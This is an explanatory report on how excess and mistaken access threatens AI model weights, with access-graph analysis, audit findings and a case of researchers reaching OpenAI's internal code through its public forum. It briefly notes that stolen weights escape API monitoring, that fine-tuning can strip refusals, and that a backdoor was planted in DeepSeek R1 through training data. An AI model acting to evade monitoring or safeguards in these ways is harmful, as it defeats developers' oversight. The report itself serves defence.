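# Access sprawl and misconfiguration as a threat to frontier model weights

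## Model weights, who can reach them, and how access is controlled

Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make up an artificial intelligence model. They are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable of their time, usually keep the weights secret. Much of the writing on how they could lose the weights is about hackers and foreign spies, but a developer can also lose them through access that it granted. Employees change teams and keep their old permissions, or an engineer in a hurry opens a folder to the wrong group. After a year or two, hundreds of people and programs can reach files that only a handful of them need, a problem security specialists call access sprawl.

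### Weights and checkpoints

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers, multiplies them by its weights in one layer after another, and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). The weights are numbers that start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the predictions get better. The trained model's abilities are stored almost entirely in the weights. The rest is in the architecture, a far shorter description of how the layers fit together.

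RAND, an American research organisation, argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that weights need guarding because a thief can run a model without paying to train it. The computing cost of training was estimated at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief would also need hardware and the model's architecture, which many employees know and which the structure of the files may reveal.

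A copy of the weights also frees its holder from the developer's safeguards. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, points out that developers monitor what customers do through the API, the channel by which outside programs send requests to the model. Someone with a private copy doesn't use the API and so avoids this monitoring. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with the weights can remove the refusals with a short round of further training, called fine-tuning.

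Weight files are large, which helps the defender somewhat. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills two terabytes. But RAND notes that models still perform decently with only four bits per weight. At that precision the same model fits into half a terabyte, so a thief need not take the full-size version.

Training a frontier model takes weeks or months on thousands of chips, and chips fail, so the training program regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and can resume from the latest one. A checkpoint from late in the run is nearly as capable as the finished model, and one from before safety training has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

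### Where the copies sit and who needs them

People and programs need four kinds of access to weights. Reading means opening the files, and anyone who can read them can copy them. Writing means changing or replacing the files. Running means sending the model input and getting output back without opening or changing the files. Administering means controlling the machines or the permissions, and an administrator can often grant themselves the other three kinds of access.

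RAND names five environments in which weights need protection: training, research on the trained model, internal deployment for the developer's staff, public deployment through the API, and on-premises deployment, where another organisation runs the model. Checkpoint storage and evaluation systems also hold copies of the weights.

| Place | What happens there | Access that the work needs |
|---|---|---|
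| Training cluster | The training program updates the weights | Write, for the program; administer, for the engineers who keep the machines running |
| Checkpoint storage | Saved copies wait for a restart, a comparison or a release | Write, for the training program; read, for programs that load the model elsewhere |
| Research environment | Researchers fine-tune and study the trained model | Run and sometimes write; read, for some debugging and research on the model's internals |
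| Evaluation systems | Staff and outside testers look for dangerous abilities | Run, and for some tests a view of the internals |
| Inference servers | The model answers staff or customers | Read, for the serving program; run, for everyone else |
| Partners' clouds and premises | Another company hosts or runs the model | Administer, for the host's staff, over some or all of the machines |

Thiergart (2025) said in the talk *Security* that copies of weights still sometimes sat on researchers' own laptops, though she expected developers to move them back into data centres. RAND also warns of checkpoints left behind after training and of a researcher's forgotten "temporary" copy.

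Most work needs only permission to run the model, but even limited access can sometimes expose the weights. If a program returns a single weight on request, someone can call it repeatedly until they have every weight. RAND also describes a subtler case, in which a tool that lets an engineer run the model and score its output with any formula can leak the weights.

Outside testers also get access to models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts this access by depth. With black-box access, testers can only ask the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal numbers, and white-box access includes the weights, architecture, training data and development documents. Tests before release typically use development checkpoints, so a tester may handle a version that is never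 released.

Experts disagree about how many people should be able to read the weights. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo offered a calculation. If a chief executive is 98 percent sure of each of 50 people with read access, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent. With ten people, it is about 82 percent. The 98 percent figure is illustrative and the calculation treats the 50 people as independent, but it also leaves out the risk that an outsider steals an honest employee's password. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

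### Theft, tampering and unauthorised use

To steal model weights, an attacker needs read access to them or control over a program that has it. The theft is permanent because the developer cannot recall a copy. According to RAND, at least one of the most capable models of its day has already leaked.

Tampering requires write access, either to the weights or to the code and data that produce them. *AI Integrity*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which plants behaviour that serves the attacker. A subverted model might write insecure code whenever a request contains a certain phrase. Some tampering requires no permissions inside the company. According to IAPS, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted a backdoor in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 2025 by leaving text in public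 code repositories that were used to train it.

Unauthorised use requires only permission to run the model. Someone with that permission can send requests to an unreleased model, perhaps a version without safeguards, and get its outputs without obtaining the weights. The developer can stop this by revoking the person's access, which would not stop someone who had stolen the weights. RAND's report covers only the theft, copying and mimicry of weights, so a high score on its scale does not guarantee protection against tampering or against an employee who uses an unreleased model without authorisation.

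### How an access system works

When someone tries to open a file, the access system checks who they are and whether they have permission. An identity is any person, program or AI agent that the system recognises. A program has its own identity, called a service account, so it can work while nobody is logged in. An identity proves who it is with a credential, such as a password, a physical security key or, for a program, a long string of secret characters. The system cannot distinguish a password's owner from a thief who enters the same password.

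A permission is the right to do one kind of thing to one resource, such as reading a particular folder. Setting permissions one by one for thousands of employees would take too long, so administrators use shortcuts. A group is a named set of identities, and a permission given to the group applies to every member, including people who join later. A role is a set of permissions that go with a job. Folders usually pass their settings down to the folders inside them. Because of these shortcuts, the list of names on a folder is a poor guide to who can open it. The important measure is effective access, which is everything an identity can reach, directly or through groups, other accounts and systems it controls.

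Single sign-on lets an employee use one login for many systems. The company can then revoke a departing employee's access in one place, but a stolen login also gives an attacker access to more systems. Logs record which account did what and when, but they can help stop misuse only if someone reads them.

Access should follow the principle of least privilege, which means an identity has only the permissions its current task needs. RAND expects this even at its lowest security level, but at that level permissions are based on a few broad roles, such as engineering, human resources and IT. A company can meet that standard and still give every engineer the same wide access.

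### Sprawl, creep, misconfiguration and drift

A hypothetical developer keeps the checkpoints of an unreleased model in one folder. In January the security team approves access for eight identities, six researchers and two service accounts. By June three of the researchers have moved to other teams, where they gained new permissions and kept their old ones. This gradual build-up of permissions that nobody removes is called privilege creep. Meanwhile, an engineer who wanted to share some charts shared the parent folder instead of the one containing them, which let 300 more people read the checkpoints. This is a misconfiguration, a setting that gives different access from what its owner intended. As a result, 308 identities can read the folder, though only five need to. This excess of access is called access sprawl.

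Drift is the growing gap between the access that the developer approved and the access that exists. Here the drift is 300 identities rather than 303, because the three researchers who moved are still on January's list. Comparing access to the folder with that list would reveal the misconfiguration but not the creep. If the team had approved all 308 identities in January to save itself trouble, there would be no drift, but just as many identities would have access they do not need.

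### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

The usual measure of weight security also comes from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled nine categories of attack vectors, 38 in all, that an attacker could use to get closer to the weights. RAND included a vector if it found a real case on any digital system, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

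*Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop an OC3 attacker.

| Category | Who belongs in it | Rough resources for one operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
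| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have far less money but start with access | SL3 |
| OC4 | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's help | SL4 |
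| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

Insiders do not appear until OC3, so a developer at SL2 has not yet planned for misuse by its own staff. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on reaching SL5, guessed in May 2025 that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and working towards SL3, with some well behind. This is one informed person's estimate, now a year and a half old, because companies do not publish their security levels. When RAND wrote its report, no one could reach SL5.

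Four of the 38 vectors are little more than excess or mistaken access. One is a wrong setting or a security policy that nobody put into effect. Another is an extra copy of the weights in a less guarded place. The other two are neglected secondary ways in, such as the procedure for a forgotten password, and credentials that an employee has left where an attacker can find them. Many other vectors grow more dangerous as access spreads. Tricking, bribing or blackmailing an employee, planting a job candidate and breaking into a supplier can all give the attacker someone's valid access, and with it whatever that person could reach. RAND stresses that strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. A thief can take a forgotten copy of the weights no matter how well the developer guards the main one.

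The framework's recommended controls include caps on the number of people with each kind of access. RAND has since extended the framework from weights to know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways to steal the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper. A stolen technique can improve every later model, but only if the thief has the chips and staff to use it, whereas stolen weights are useful immediately. Weights are easier to guard because a developer can keep them on a few servers, while someone may be able to pass on a good idea in a short conversation.

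The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated exploiting exposed credentials and misconfigurations as feasible for every category of attacker, down to an amateur with $1,000. Such attacks take little technical skill and succeed mainly because of failures in the defender's people and processes. Only 20 experts gave ratings, and they were judging threats to know-how rather than weights, but both vectors were already on the 2024 list of attack vectors for weights.

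## How to count who can really reach the weights

A developer can keep to RAND's caps on access to the weights only if it counts correctly who has that access. A count based on the list of approved readers will be too low, because some people who aren't on the list can get the files by another route.

### From the access matrix to the access graph

The access matrix, which the computer scientist Butler Lampson described in 1971, is the standard way to write down who can do what. Each row is an identity and each column is something an identity can act on. The cell where they meet lists the permissions. Identities can have columns too, because one identity may control another. In the matrix below, the loading account is a service account that copies the weights from storage onto the chips that run the model.

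| | Weights folder | Loading account | Storage cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | read | | |
| Loading account | read | | |
| Engineer | | run jobs as | |
| Cluster administrator | | | change permissions |

The weights column lists two readers, the researcher and the loading account. The engineer's cell is empty, but the engineer can write a job that runs as the loading account and copies the weights to a folder the engineer can open. The administrator's cell is also empty, but the administrator can grant themselves access at any time.

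These routes are easier to see when the same information is drawn as a network, called an access graph. The nodes are identities, groups and resources, and the edges are arrows meaning "can read", "can act as" or "can change the permissions of". Group membership counts as "can act as". Following the arrows from an identity shows its effective access.

To count who can reach the weights, a program starts at the weights folder and follows the arrows backwards, marking every identity it finds, until there are no new ones. It marks each identity only once, so a person with three routes to the weights still counts as one person.

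The count is accurate only if the edges are, and deciding whether to include some of them takes judgement. The engineer in the matrix can read the weights only if the job system runs whatever code the engineer writes. If it accepts only reviewed programs that return the model's answers, the engineer can run the model but not copy it, and the edge doesn't belong in a count of readers.

### Fifteen approved readers, 283 real ones

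A hypothetical developer has approved 15 researchers to read the weights of an unreleased model. They belong to a group that has read permission on the folder. Later somebody put another group, an evaluation team of 60, inside the researchers' group, and its members inherited the permission. Eight administrators run the storage cluster and can change the permissions on anything in it. Finally, 200 engineers can submit jobs under a service account that reads the weights. Nobody belongs to more than one of these sets, so the number of people with a path to the weights is

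15 + 60 + 8 + 200 = 283.

The approved list has 15 names. With Nevo's illustrative figure of 98 percent confidence in each person, the chance that nobody leaks the weights is about 74 percent with 15 people and about 0.3 percent with 283.

The developer can also use the graph to decide what to fix first. For each edge, it can count the people who would lose their last path to the weights if it removed only that edge.

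| Edge removed | People who lose access | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers can act as the service account | 200 | 83 |
| Service account can read the weights | 200 | 83 |
| Evaluation team belongs to the researchers' group | 60 | 223 |
| Administrators can change the cluster's permissions | 8 | 275 |

The developer should first cut the edge between the engineers and the service account. It can do this by running the engineers' ordinary jobs under a different account that has no access to the weights. Removing the service account's own read permission would shut out the same 200 people, but it would also stop the model from loading. If ten engineers need to load the model, the developer can add them back by name, which brings the count to 93. Removing the evaluation team from the researchers' group would then leave 33. The eight administrators are harder to remove because somebody has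 to keep the cluster running.

Adding up the lists works here only because nobody is on more than one. If 20 of the engineers were also on the evaluation team, the total would be 263, and removing the engineers' edge would shut out only 180 people, because the other 20 would still get in through the group.

### Whether a permission can leak later

A search of the graph shows who can reach the weights through the edges that exist today. But permissions change, and a developer also wants to know whether some series of allowed changes could give the wrong person access. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved that no program can answer this question for every access system.

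They modelled an access system as a matrix plus a fixed list of commands that change it. Each command checks whether certain permissions are in certain cells and, if they are, carries out basic operations such as adding or deleting a permission or creating an identity. One command might let the owner of any file give another identity permission to read it. A permission leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that didn't have it before. Before checking for leaks, an analyst sets aside the identities trusted to hand out the permission, since otherwise almost every system would count as leaky.

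The proof uses the Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can tell, for every such machine, whether it will eventually stop. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed how to make an access matrix imitate any Turing machine. Each identity stands for one square of the tape, and a permission the identity holds over itself stands for the symbol on that square. Another permission links each square to the next, and creating a new identity makes the tape longer. The commands copy the machine's moves and add one particular permission only when the machine stops. A program that could always tell whether that permission leaks could therefore always tell whether the machine stops, which Turing showed is impossible.

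Despite this result, someone may still be able to prove that a particular access system is safe. The 1976 paper shows that a program can always determine whether a system is safe if each command performs only one basic operation. A program can also do so if no command creates new identities or resources, although the calculation may take impractically long.

Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder found a much easier case in *A Linear Time Algorithm for Deciding Subject Security* (1977). They studied the take-grant model, in which permissions can spread in only two ways. An identity with the "take" right over another can acquire any permission the other has. With the "grant" right, it can give the other any permission it has itself. Identities can also create new nodes and give up permissions.

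Permissions in this model can travel against the direction of an arrow if people cooperate. Suppose Ana can read the weights and can take permissions from Ben, while Ben has no rights over Ana at all. Ben can still get access in four steps:

1. Ben creates a new account, over which he has both take and grant rights.
2. Ana takes from Ben the right to grant permissions to the new account.
3. Ana grants the new account permission to read the weights.
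4. Ben takes that permission from the new account.

Lipton and Snyder proved that, when every node is an identity that can act, one identity can obtain a permission over another if a chain of take and grant edges connects it to an identity that already has that permission. The edges can point in either direction. A program can check this in time proportional to the graph's size.

Developers should restrict the ways permissions can change, because a short, fixed list of changes is much easier to audit than custom scripts that create accounts and grant permissions whenever some condition holds. Even simple conditions can add hidden edges. If a folder opens to any account with the label "frontier project", everyone who can edit account labels can in effect change the folder's permissions, and the graph needs an edge for each of them. Running each job with the permissions of the person who submitted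 it avoids another hidden edge, the one that let in 200 engineers in the example.

Some useful access rules, such as two-party authorization, don't fit the take-grant model. Under two-party authorization, a sensitive action needs a second person's approval, so two people together can reach weights that neither can reach alone. A search from one person at a time should stop at an edge that requires a second approval, so an auditor who worries about collusion also has to search from pairs. The model also leaves out the possibility that Ana copies the weights and gives them to Ben without changing any permissions.

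### How far one break-in spreads

An outside attacker can also get in by breaking into the machines that the 283 people in the example use. In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) measured how far such a break-in could spread inside one large, unnamed organisation, using records of its logins and permissions from eight and a half days in March 2007.

Dunagan and colleagues studied what they call identity snowball attacks, which exploit the convenience of single sign-on. When Alice logs in to a machine, it stores a digital ticket that lets it act on her behalf. An attacker who controls the machine can use the ticket to break into the machines that Alice administers, collect the tickets of other people who log in there, and repeat the process. After the first break-in, the attacker may not need another software flaw, because the tickets are working as designed.

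Their graph had 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 security groups as nodes, connected by about 4.5 million edges of four types. Edges ran from each machine to the accounts that had logged in there, from each account to the groups it belonged to, and from accounts and groups to the machines they could administer. About 3.7 million of the edges were group memberships.

The researchers picked 1,000 machines at random from those where somebody had logged in during the period. From 981 of them, an attacker could reach more than 1,000 other machines. The researchers kept the exact figures above 1,000 confidential. This calculation assumes that people keep logging in to the same machines, which favours the attacker. So the researchers also tried assumptions that favour the defender, in which tickets disappear immediately and no login is repeated. In that test, on 100 machines, the median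 attacker still reached more than 700 machines within a day and more than 1,000 within four days.

The Heat-ray program looks for a small number of edges whose removal would break the graph into separate parts. It samples the shortest paths through the graph and counts how many cross each edge. An edge that many paths cross is a good candidate for removal, but somebody may need it for their work. The program shows an administrator 900 proposals at a time, each for a single edge or a group of edges, and the administrator marks some to cut and some to keep. From these answers it learns to estimate which other edges would be disruptive to remove, then produces new proposals.

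The number of sampled machines that could threaten more than 1,000 others fell from 981 to 453 after one round, and to 41 after ten. The work took less than three hours, and 1,745 of the 9,000 proposals were acceptable. Much of the early improvement came from removing a few settings that gave thousands of accounts administrative rights on a machine. The first round removed only nine such grants to large groups, along with 69 cases in which automated scripts logged in to many machines with a powerful account.

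Dunagan and colleagues also tested simpler rules that rank each group or account by its own properties, without using the rest of the graph. They gave each rule a similar number of proposals.

| Method | Sampled machines, out of 1,000, that could still reach over 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| No changes | 981 |
| Let powerful accounts log in to only one machine each | over 776 |
| Remove administrative rights from groups with many members and many machines | over 503 |
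| Both of these rules | over 240 |
| Ten rounds of Heat-ray | 41 |

Another rule, removing administrative rights from the largest groups, achieved little because only 2.4 percent of the 3,000 largest groups had such rights anywhere. A huge group can be harmless if it has no important permissions, while a smaller one may connect half the company to its most sensitive machines. An administrator who looks at one group at a time cannot easily tell which groups are dangerous.

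The 96 percent is a calculated reduction in possible attacks. The researchers themselves judged which changes were acceptable, using guidelines they had developed with the organisation's administrators. They examined only one organisation, almost twenty years ago, though they expected many others to have the same problem. *The epidemiology of lateral movement* (2019) also maps a network's logins from data on administrator accounts, and likewise says that access policies in large companies are hard to audit.

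Heat-ray had to protect every machine in the organisation, and finding the best cuts for that is so hard that the program only approximates them. An AI developer protecting its weights has an easier problem in this respect, because it knows which nodes matter. It can look for the smallest set of edges that separates those nodes from, say, every ordinary employee's laptop, and fast methods for finding that set exactly have existed for decades. Some paths will remain whatever the developer does. Heat-ray could not get from 41 to zero partly because powerful administrators have to log in somewhere.

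### From a public forum to OpenAI's code

In July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron found a path from OpenAI's public user forum to its internal code. They made the finding public on 13 September. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes the path, which can be drawn as a graph with four edges.

| From | To | Why the edge existed |
|---|---|---|
| A forum user | The forum's server | A flaw in software that processed uploaded images |
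| The forum's server | ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had logged in to the forum | A misconfiguration in OpenAI's single sign-on system |
| An employee's Codex account | OpenAI's organisation on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code | The account was connected to GitHub |
| OpenAI's GitHub organisation | An internal code repository | The employee had permission to use it |

Users can connect Codex, OpenAI's tool for writing software, to other services so that it can work on their files. OpenAI's employees used the forum as customers did and logged in through the same sign-on system. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* that this system also manages employees' access to sensitive internal systems. The shared sign-on therefore connected a public website to some of the company's most closely guarded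 code.

The researchers began examining the forum's software on 23 July, with help from Anthropic's Claude models. Early on 25 July they gained control of the forum's server, and a few hours later they reported the problem to OpenAI. That afternoon they got into several employees' accounts. To prove the extent of their access without reading anything sensitive, they used one employee's Codex account to propose a harmless change to the internal repository. They then stopped testing, less than 72 hours after they began.

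They did not report reaching any model weights, but according to Deutscher, sources told the *Wall Street Journal* that the repository they reached contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". A rival could use such know-how to build better models. rootxharsh and colleagues point out that employees could also connect Slack and email to their accounts, so an attacker might have reached other systems through those services. Whether an attacker could have reached weights this way would depend on what else those accounts and services gave access to.

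OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed its side of the problem about 14 hours after the first report. Discourse, which makes the forum software, had its own fix ready two days later. OpenAI had closed the path to its code by cutting the second edge before the first was fixed. On 1 September it paid the researchers $6,500 for finding the sign-on fault. OpenAI said the payment did not cover their attack on the forum, because its rules for outside researchers explicitly excluded testing there.

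A list of people with access to the repository would have correctly included the employee, but it would not have shown the path from the forum. An access graph drawn from OpenAI's intended settings would also have missed that path, because its first two edges were not supposed to exist. One way to allow for unknown software flaws is to assume, as Dunagan and colleagues do, that an attacker already controls some machine, and then trace what that machine can reach. A public forum is a sensible place to start, but the search would have found the way into employees' accounts only if somebody had first tested how the sign-on system actually behaved. On 6 November OpenAI announced that it would work with Hacktron to test its connections to outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026).

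## How permissions build up and why periodic reviews leave them in place

Privilege creep happens through ordinary requests that managers had good reason to approve. It takes months or years, whereas a wrong setting can open a folder to hundreds of people in a second.

### From request to departure

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer needs to read a checkpoint folder to find out why a model will not load. She doesn't know exactly which permissions the work requires, and the quickest request is for whatever a colleague on the project already has. If that colleague has been with the company for five years, she may get at once all the permissions the colleague has built up in that time.

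Her manager approves the request, knowing what she is working on but perhaps not what each permission allows. The administrator who changes the settings has the opposite problem. Bauer, Cranor and colleagues (2009), in *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management*, found this split when they interviewed 13 people who manage access at two universities and three non-profit organisations. The interviewees who decided who should have access usually couldn't see the current settings without asking for a report. Those who put the decisions into the access system could see the settings but often didn't know what they should be.

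The engineer fixes the fault in two weeks and no longer needs to read the folder. Nobody files a request to remove her access, because she has no reason to think about it again and the administrator has no way of knowing that she has finished.

Six months later she moves to another team. Her new manager asks for new permissions, and her old manager, who is no longer responsible for her, may want her to keep the old ones for a while so that she can answer questions. Some old and new permissions are dangerous together even if each is harmless alone. Bauer and colleagues give the example of Société Générale, a French bank that reported a $7.2 billion trading loss in 2008. In their account, an employee moved from a job monitoring trades to a job making them and kept access from the first job. He used that access and his knowledge of the bank's checks to trade far beyond its limits. An AI developer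 would run a similar risk if someone who could edit the security logs moved to a team that handles weights and kept that permission.

When the engineer leaves the company, an administrator can close her main account in one step, but only if someone tells them she has left. Six of the people Bauer and colleagues interviewed described staff changes that nobody had told them about. One network administrator said that when he disabled a departed employee's account, the department sometimes complained because it was letting the replacement use that account. A file server administrator would ask a folder's owner to approve a change and learn that the owner had left the university.

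One of the universities had largely solved this problem for its central card system. The system took its data from the Registrar, so people lost their general access automatically when they left. Individual departments still had to manage access to their own rooms and files.

Eight of the eleven interviews concerned doors rather than files, and none took place at a for-profit company. Sinclair's *Access Control In and For the Real World* (2013) partly fills this gap with two studies involving 52 people at four companies in finance, software and health care. She called current practice "dysfunctional at best" and blamed false assumptions about how organisations work. An earlier chapter by Sinclair and Smith, *Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control*, also drew on fieldwork in finance and health care. It describes a mismatch between what the people running these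 systems want and what researchers and vendors offer.

### Why people grant more than they remove

If an engineer lacks a permission she needs, she can't work, and her manager hears about it the same day. If she has a permission she doesn't need, nothing happens unless she misuses it or someone steals her password. That may take years, and by then nobody may remember who approved the access. Refusing a request is therefore certain to cause the manager trouble right away, while approving it exposes the company to a small risk that will probably never be traced back to the manager.

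Approvers also have to decide on the spot, according to Bartsch and Sasse (2012) in *Guiding Decisions on Authorization Policies*, and whether they favour business needs or security depends on their position. A manager whose project is late is likely to favour business needs.

Giving employees too little access also creates risk. Schneier, in *Real-World Access Control*, describes a trade-off, since employees need enough access to do their jobs but each addition brings more risk. A security team may not find out when it is refusing too much. *How users bypass access control*, a study of 118 people at a multinational company, warns that the people who make security decisions often don't see problems with permissions. Employees who cannot get access may borrow a colleague's login or keep a private copy of what they need. For model weights, a private copy would be worse than an approved permission,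 because approved access is logged and use of a copy on a laptop may not be. A developer that wants to remove permissions aggressively also has to make it quick to get them back.

### A model of the build-up

A little arithmetic shows how far the imbalance can go. Suppose a team receives *g* new permissions each month, and administrators remove a share *r* of those it already holds. If the team holds *H* permissions this month, next month it will hold

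*H* − *rH* + *g*.

At first *H* is small, so removals are few and the total grows. It stops growing when removals equal grants, which happens when *rH* = *g*, or

*H* = *g*/*r*.

If the team receives 10 permissions a month and needs each for six months, it needs 60 at any one time. If administrators remove 3 percent of the team's permissions each month, the total settles at 10/0.03, or about 333. At least 273 of these, or 82 percent, are no longer needed. A team that starts with none will hold about 102 after one year, 173 after two and 280 after five, so the increase in any single month looks unremarkable.

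The average permission lasts 1/*r* months. At 3 percent that is 33 months, more than five times as long as anyone needs it.

| Share removed each month | Average life of a permission | Total the team ends up with | Minimum excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 100 months | 1,000 | 940 |
| 3 percent | 33 months | 333 | 273 |
| 6 percent | 17 months | 167 | 107 |
| 10 percent | 10 months | 100 | 40 |
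| 16.7 percent | 6 months | 60 | 0 |

The zero in the last row holds only if administrators remove exactly the right permissions. In practice they will sometimes remove one that somebody still needs and leave an old one in place. Removals also cluster around departures instead of happening at a steady rate. The model counts permissions rather than the people who can reach the weights, and one careless grant to a large group may matter more than a hundred small ones.

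Suppose the company cuts the 333 permissions to the 60 that the team needs. If it keeps granting 10 and removing 3 percent each month, the team will hold about 144 after a year and 202 after two. The clean-up doesn't change *g* or *r*, so the total climbs back towards 333.

### The NSA tries to cut its privileged users

The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried a clean-up of this kind after Edward Snowden, a contractor, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013. Snowden had privileged access, meaning more access than a normal user needs, such as an administrator's. In June 2013 the agency began a programme that grew to 40 security measures. They included cutting the number of privileged users and "data transfer agents", people allowed to move data on removable media such as USB drives.

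Congress asked the Department of Defense's inspector general, its internal watchdog, to check the results. *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined seven of the 40 measures and found that the agency had effectively carried out two, partly carried out two more, and failed on three, including both attempts to reduce numbers.

The agency had started without a reliable count of either group, Motherboard reported when the audit became public. Officials had tracked privileged users on a spreadsheet kept by hand, which they no longer had when the auditors asked for it. The list of data transfer agents, also kept by hand, had become corrupted in the months before the leak.

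Between July and September 2013, the agency revoked some users' privileged access and made them reapply with a justification, but it didn't ask the remaining privileged users to do the same. It recorded the reduction as complete in July 2013, though it could not show the auditors how many privileged users it had before and after. According to the DoD Inspector General, the number of privileged users then rose consistently.

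The agency was more thorough with the data transfer agents. In January 2014 it made everyone who wanted the role apply from scratch. It then counted the difference between its earlier estimate and the number of applications as a reduction, though it could not support the estimate with evidence. The number of approved agents rose over the following 12 months.

Asking people to reapply gave the NSA a useful list that it had previously lacked. The DoD Inspector General argued that the agency should have treated the list as the starting point for a reduction, not as the reduction itself. The auditors blamed the lack of a plan defining what would count as finished. A senior NSA official told them the agency had been more concerned with taking action than with assessing specific risks.

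The NSA replied that it had acted urgently after a serious breach and that its needs changed daily with world events, so some of the later growth may have been justified. Outsiders cannot judge how large the increase was because the public version of the audit redacts the counts. The agency could not have shown that the growth was justified, because it had not worked out how many privileged users its mission required. The inspector general recommended that it regularly compare the number of privileged users it had with the number it needed.

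An AI developer that discovered 283 people with a path to its weights could also make them all reapply for access. To keep the number down afterwards, it would need a target based on how many people the work requires and a faster way to remove permissions people no longer use.

### Accounts that outlast the job

Audits of US agencies show that access often remains in place after people leave, even though departures should be easy to handle because the personnel department knows who has left.

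The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general examined accounts at Customs and Border Protection (CBP). ExecutiveGov reports that CBP had no complete list of its privileged accounts and could not show that anyone had carried out the regular reviews its rules required. Its access management system also did not cover all its applications. An older audit by the same inspector general covered the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). HSToday reports that since 2019, FEMA supervisors have had to schedule the removal of access for each person who leaves. MeriTalk reports that a Treasury watchdog checked 52 people who left the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) between February and July 2025 and had been using their own devices for work.

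| Agency | Whose access the auditors checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| CBP | Employees who had left | 20 percent of sampled accounts not promptly disabled |
| CBP | Contractors who had left | 15 percent of accounts not promptly disabled |
| CBP | Employees who had changed jobs within the agency | 17 percent kept access they no longer needed |
| FEMA | People who had left | 75 percent of examined accounts active after the last workday |
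| IRS | Leavers who had used their own devices | 44 percent still in the own-device programme |

These percentages can't be used to rank the agencies, because FEMA's includes accounts that stayed open for even one extra day and the IRS's covers only one programme.

On 1 October 2025 the Treasury watchdog told the IRS about 23 people who had left but still had access, and the IRS removed it the next day. The IRS also produced evidence that none of them had entered its network after leaving. Removing the access was evidently not difficult, but for up to eight months nobody had checked whether it had been done.

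People who stop working without formally leaving are even easier to miss. *IRS Financial Reporting* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the IRS did not consistently remove access from employees on administrative leave. These employees are still on the payroll, so a system that removes access only at a departure date will leave their accounts open. An AI developer could face the same problem with staff who are on long leave or serving a notice period before joining a competitor.

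According to FedScoop, all of CBP's more than 76,000 network users had access to one highly privileged service account, which they could use to change passwords and permissions. An employee who lost some access after changing jobs could have used that account to restore it, so removing old permissions one at a time would have done little while the account stayed open to everyone.

Bauer and colleagues cite an older study of 49 insider attacks, which found that 59 percent of the attackers were former employees and 43 percent still had authorised access at the time. Because the study looked only at known attacks, it can't be used to estimate how likely a forgotten account is to lead to one, but it does show that some former employees come back and use their access.

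### What happens in an access review

The usual remedy for privilege creep is the access review, in which managers or owners periodically go through existing permissions and confirm or revoke each one. Many regulated companies have to carry out these reviews. MeriTalk reports that GAO also found the IRS was not regularly reviewing permissions across key financial and personnel systems.

Even when reviews take place, they may remove few permissions. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) cites a case study in which reviewers at an organisation revoked 1.2 percent of the permissions they reviewed (Groll, Kern and colleagues, 2021, *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling*). Baumer and colleagues also asked ten access management specialists what percentage of permissions at medium and large organisations is excessive, and the average answer was 22.8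 percent.

If both figures applied to the same 1,000 permissions, 228 would be excessive and a review would remove 12. Even if all 12 were excessive, 216 excessive ones would remain.

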